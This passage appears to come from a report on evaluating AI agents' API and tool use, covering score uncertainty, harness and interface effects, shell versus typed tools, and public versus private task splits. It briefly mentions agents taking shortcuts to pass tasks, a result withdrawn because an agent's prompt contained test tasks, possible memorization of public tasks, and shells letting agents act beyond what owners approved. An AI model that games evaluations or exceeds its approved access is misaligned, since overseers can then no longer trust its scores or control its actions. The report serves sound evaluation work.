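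Li, Ko and colleagues also keep all 20 runs of a task together. Claude Opus 5 made 10,140 runs, which would give a standard error of about 0.5 points if the runs were independent. The reported standard error is 1.9 points, so Claude's 1.1-point lead over GPT-5.4 could easily be due to chance.

The researchers' interval covers new tasks of the same kinds, but not new kinds of business. Opus 5 passed 80.7% of retail runs and 50.0% of booking runs, so its average might change a lot if the researchers added a sixth kind of business. A company that handles bookings should look at the booking column, where GPT-5.4 leads with 68.1%.

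The choice of grader adds uncertainty that neither method covers. In *MCP-Atlas*, three language models each graded every answer, and each tested model's score varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points across graders. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second, third or fifth, depending on the grader.

### The model, the harness and the interface

Leaderboards usually list scores by model, but each score depends on both the model and its harness. SlackBench, by Li and colleagues, tests several models in more than one harness.

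| Model | In its maker's harness | In OpenHands | In Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.3% | 38.8% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 51.9% | 48.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.7% | 45.9% | 45.8% |

Gemini ranks first when each model runs in its maker's own harness, but last in the other two harnesses. The benchmark has only 140 questions, so some of the smaller differences may be chance, but Gemini trails GPT-5.5 by 13 points in OpenHands. Scores also depend on settings. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.8% with low reasoning effort and 67.6% with high.

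Wan and colleagues ran every model in the same plain harness, which makes the comparison between models cleaner but may put a model at a disadvantage if its maker trained it to work with different software. A company choosing a product would learn more from a test in the harness it plans to use.

The interface to the data can matter even more. In another SlackBench experiment, agents read the workspace's messages from exported files with ordinary command-line programs instead of calling MCP tools. All seven agents improved, by an average of 7.85 percentage points. The gains ranged from 1.0 point for Claude Opus 5.5 to 16.1 for GPT-5.4 Mini. Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by 11 points with MCP tools but was slightly behind it with files.

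The files also cut the cost for Opus 5.5 by 54%. Agents with MCP tools relied heavily on a message search that returned a lot of extra data, while agents with files spent most of their calls reading. Giving agents files may be better for a team that can export its messages every night.

When an agent is given Slack messages as files, its score no longer tests whether it can get them through an API, because somebody has already connected to Slack, fetched every page and saved the result. The score is still a useful measure of searching and reasoning, since the agent has to work out which conversations matter. The same applies to the AutomationBench runs in which agents received only the tools they needed.

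Agents that use a command line don't always bypass APIs, however. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared interfaces on TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company with four internal services. One group of agents had 60 "typed" tools, each with a fixed purpose and fixed parameters. Another had only a shell, a command line that can run almost any program.

| Interface | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
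|---|---|---|
| Typed tools, called one at a time | 44.9% | 45.3% |
| Typed tools, called from programs the agent writes | 52.9% | 45.1% |
| Shell only | 69.4% | 67.1% |
| Shell and typed tools | 67.2% | 66.3% |

Here the shell agents often used programs that send HTTP requests, so they were probably still calling the services' APIs, but with fewer ready-made tools. Their higher scores are therefore better evidence of API skill than the gains from SlackBench's exported files. On a second benchmark, which mostly involved analyzing documents, agents with a shell scored only 4.8 to 7.4 points higher than agents with typed tools.

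Mak and colleagues had to write the 60 tools themselves because the benchmark has none, and a better set might have narrowed the gap. A shell also lets an agent do things its owner never approved. They recommend a shell only where the company can isolate the agent, and otherwise suggest programs restricted to approved tools.

### Public and private tasks

Publishing a benchmark's tasks lets other researchers check them, but it also lets developers train models on them, deliberately or not. Some benchmarks therefore publish one set and keep another private. *MCP-Atlas* divided its 1,000 tasks at random into two halves and published one.

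Nineteen of the 20 models scored higher on the public half. The differences ranged from −0.8 points for Kimi K2.5 to +9.6 for one of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's models averaged +8.4, Google's +5.2 and Anthropic's +4.8.

These gaps don't prove that any model memorized the tasks. A random split can leave one half slightly easier, and because every model is tested on the same two halves, an easier public half would raise nearly all the public scores. With 500 tasks in each half and a pass rate of 65%, the difference between the halves has a standard error of about three points. An uneven split could therefore explain much of the gap that the models share, but it less easily explains why the gap is larger for OpenAI's models. *MCP-Atlas* treats the pattern as a reason to investigate and notes that each group contains only a few models.

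Older models can help separate the two explanations. If models trained before the tasks came out score five points higher on the public half, five points is a reasonable estimate of the difference in difficulty. If a newer model has a gap of twelve points, memorization is one possible explanation for the other seven.

Private tasks have disadvantages too. Outsiders can't check them for wrong answers or impossible instructions, and running a model on its provider's servers reveals the tasks to the provider. Publishing some tasks of the same kind, as Zapier does for AutomationBench, at least lets others judge their quality. APIFlow-Bench has published all its tasks so far, so its future scores will be harder to interpret until the planned private set exists.

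### What a report should state

Readers need the following information to interpret a score:

- The tools that the agent received, including any search function, along with the harness, its version and the model's reasoning effort.
- The access that the tester supplied, such as accounts, credentials and scopes, and which of these the agent had to obtain itself.
- Every action by a person during the run, from approving a login to copying data.
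- The sites and systems that the agent could reach over the network, and whether the tasks or answers were available there.
- The number of tasks, separate environments and runs per task, with the average pass rate, pass^k and the method for calculating intervals. Refusals and runs that the harness interrupted need their own counts.
- The cost and time per run. On the longest APIFlow-Bench chains, GPT-5.5 cost about 17 cents per run and DeepSeek V4 Flash less than one cent, for a score only 3.6 points lower.
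- Who or what reviewed the logs, how many they covered and how many passes involved a shortcut, so that readers can calculate a solve rate. Later corrections belong here too. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page, for example, has a dated notice explaining why it withdrew the results of an agent whose prompt contained test tasks.
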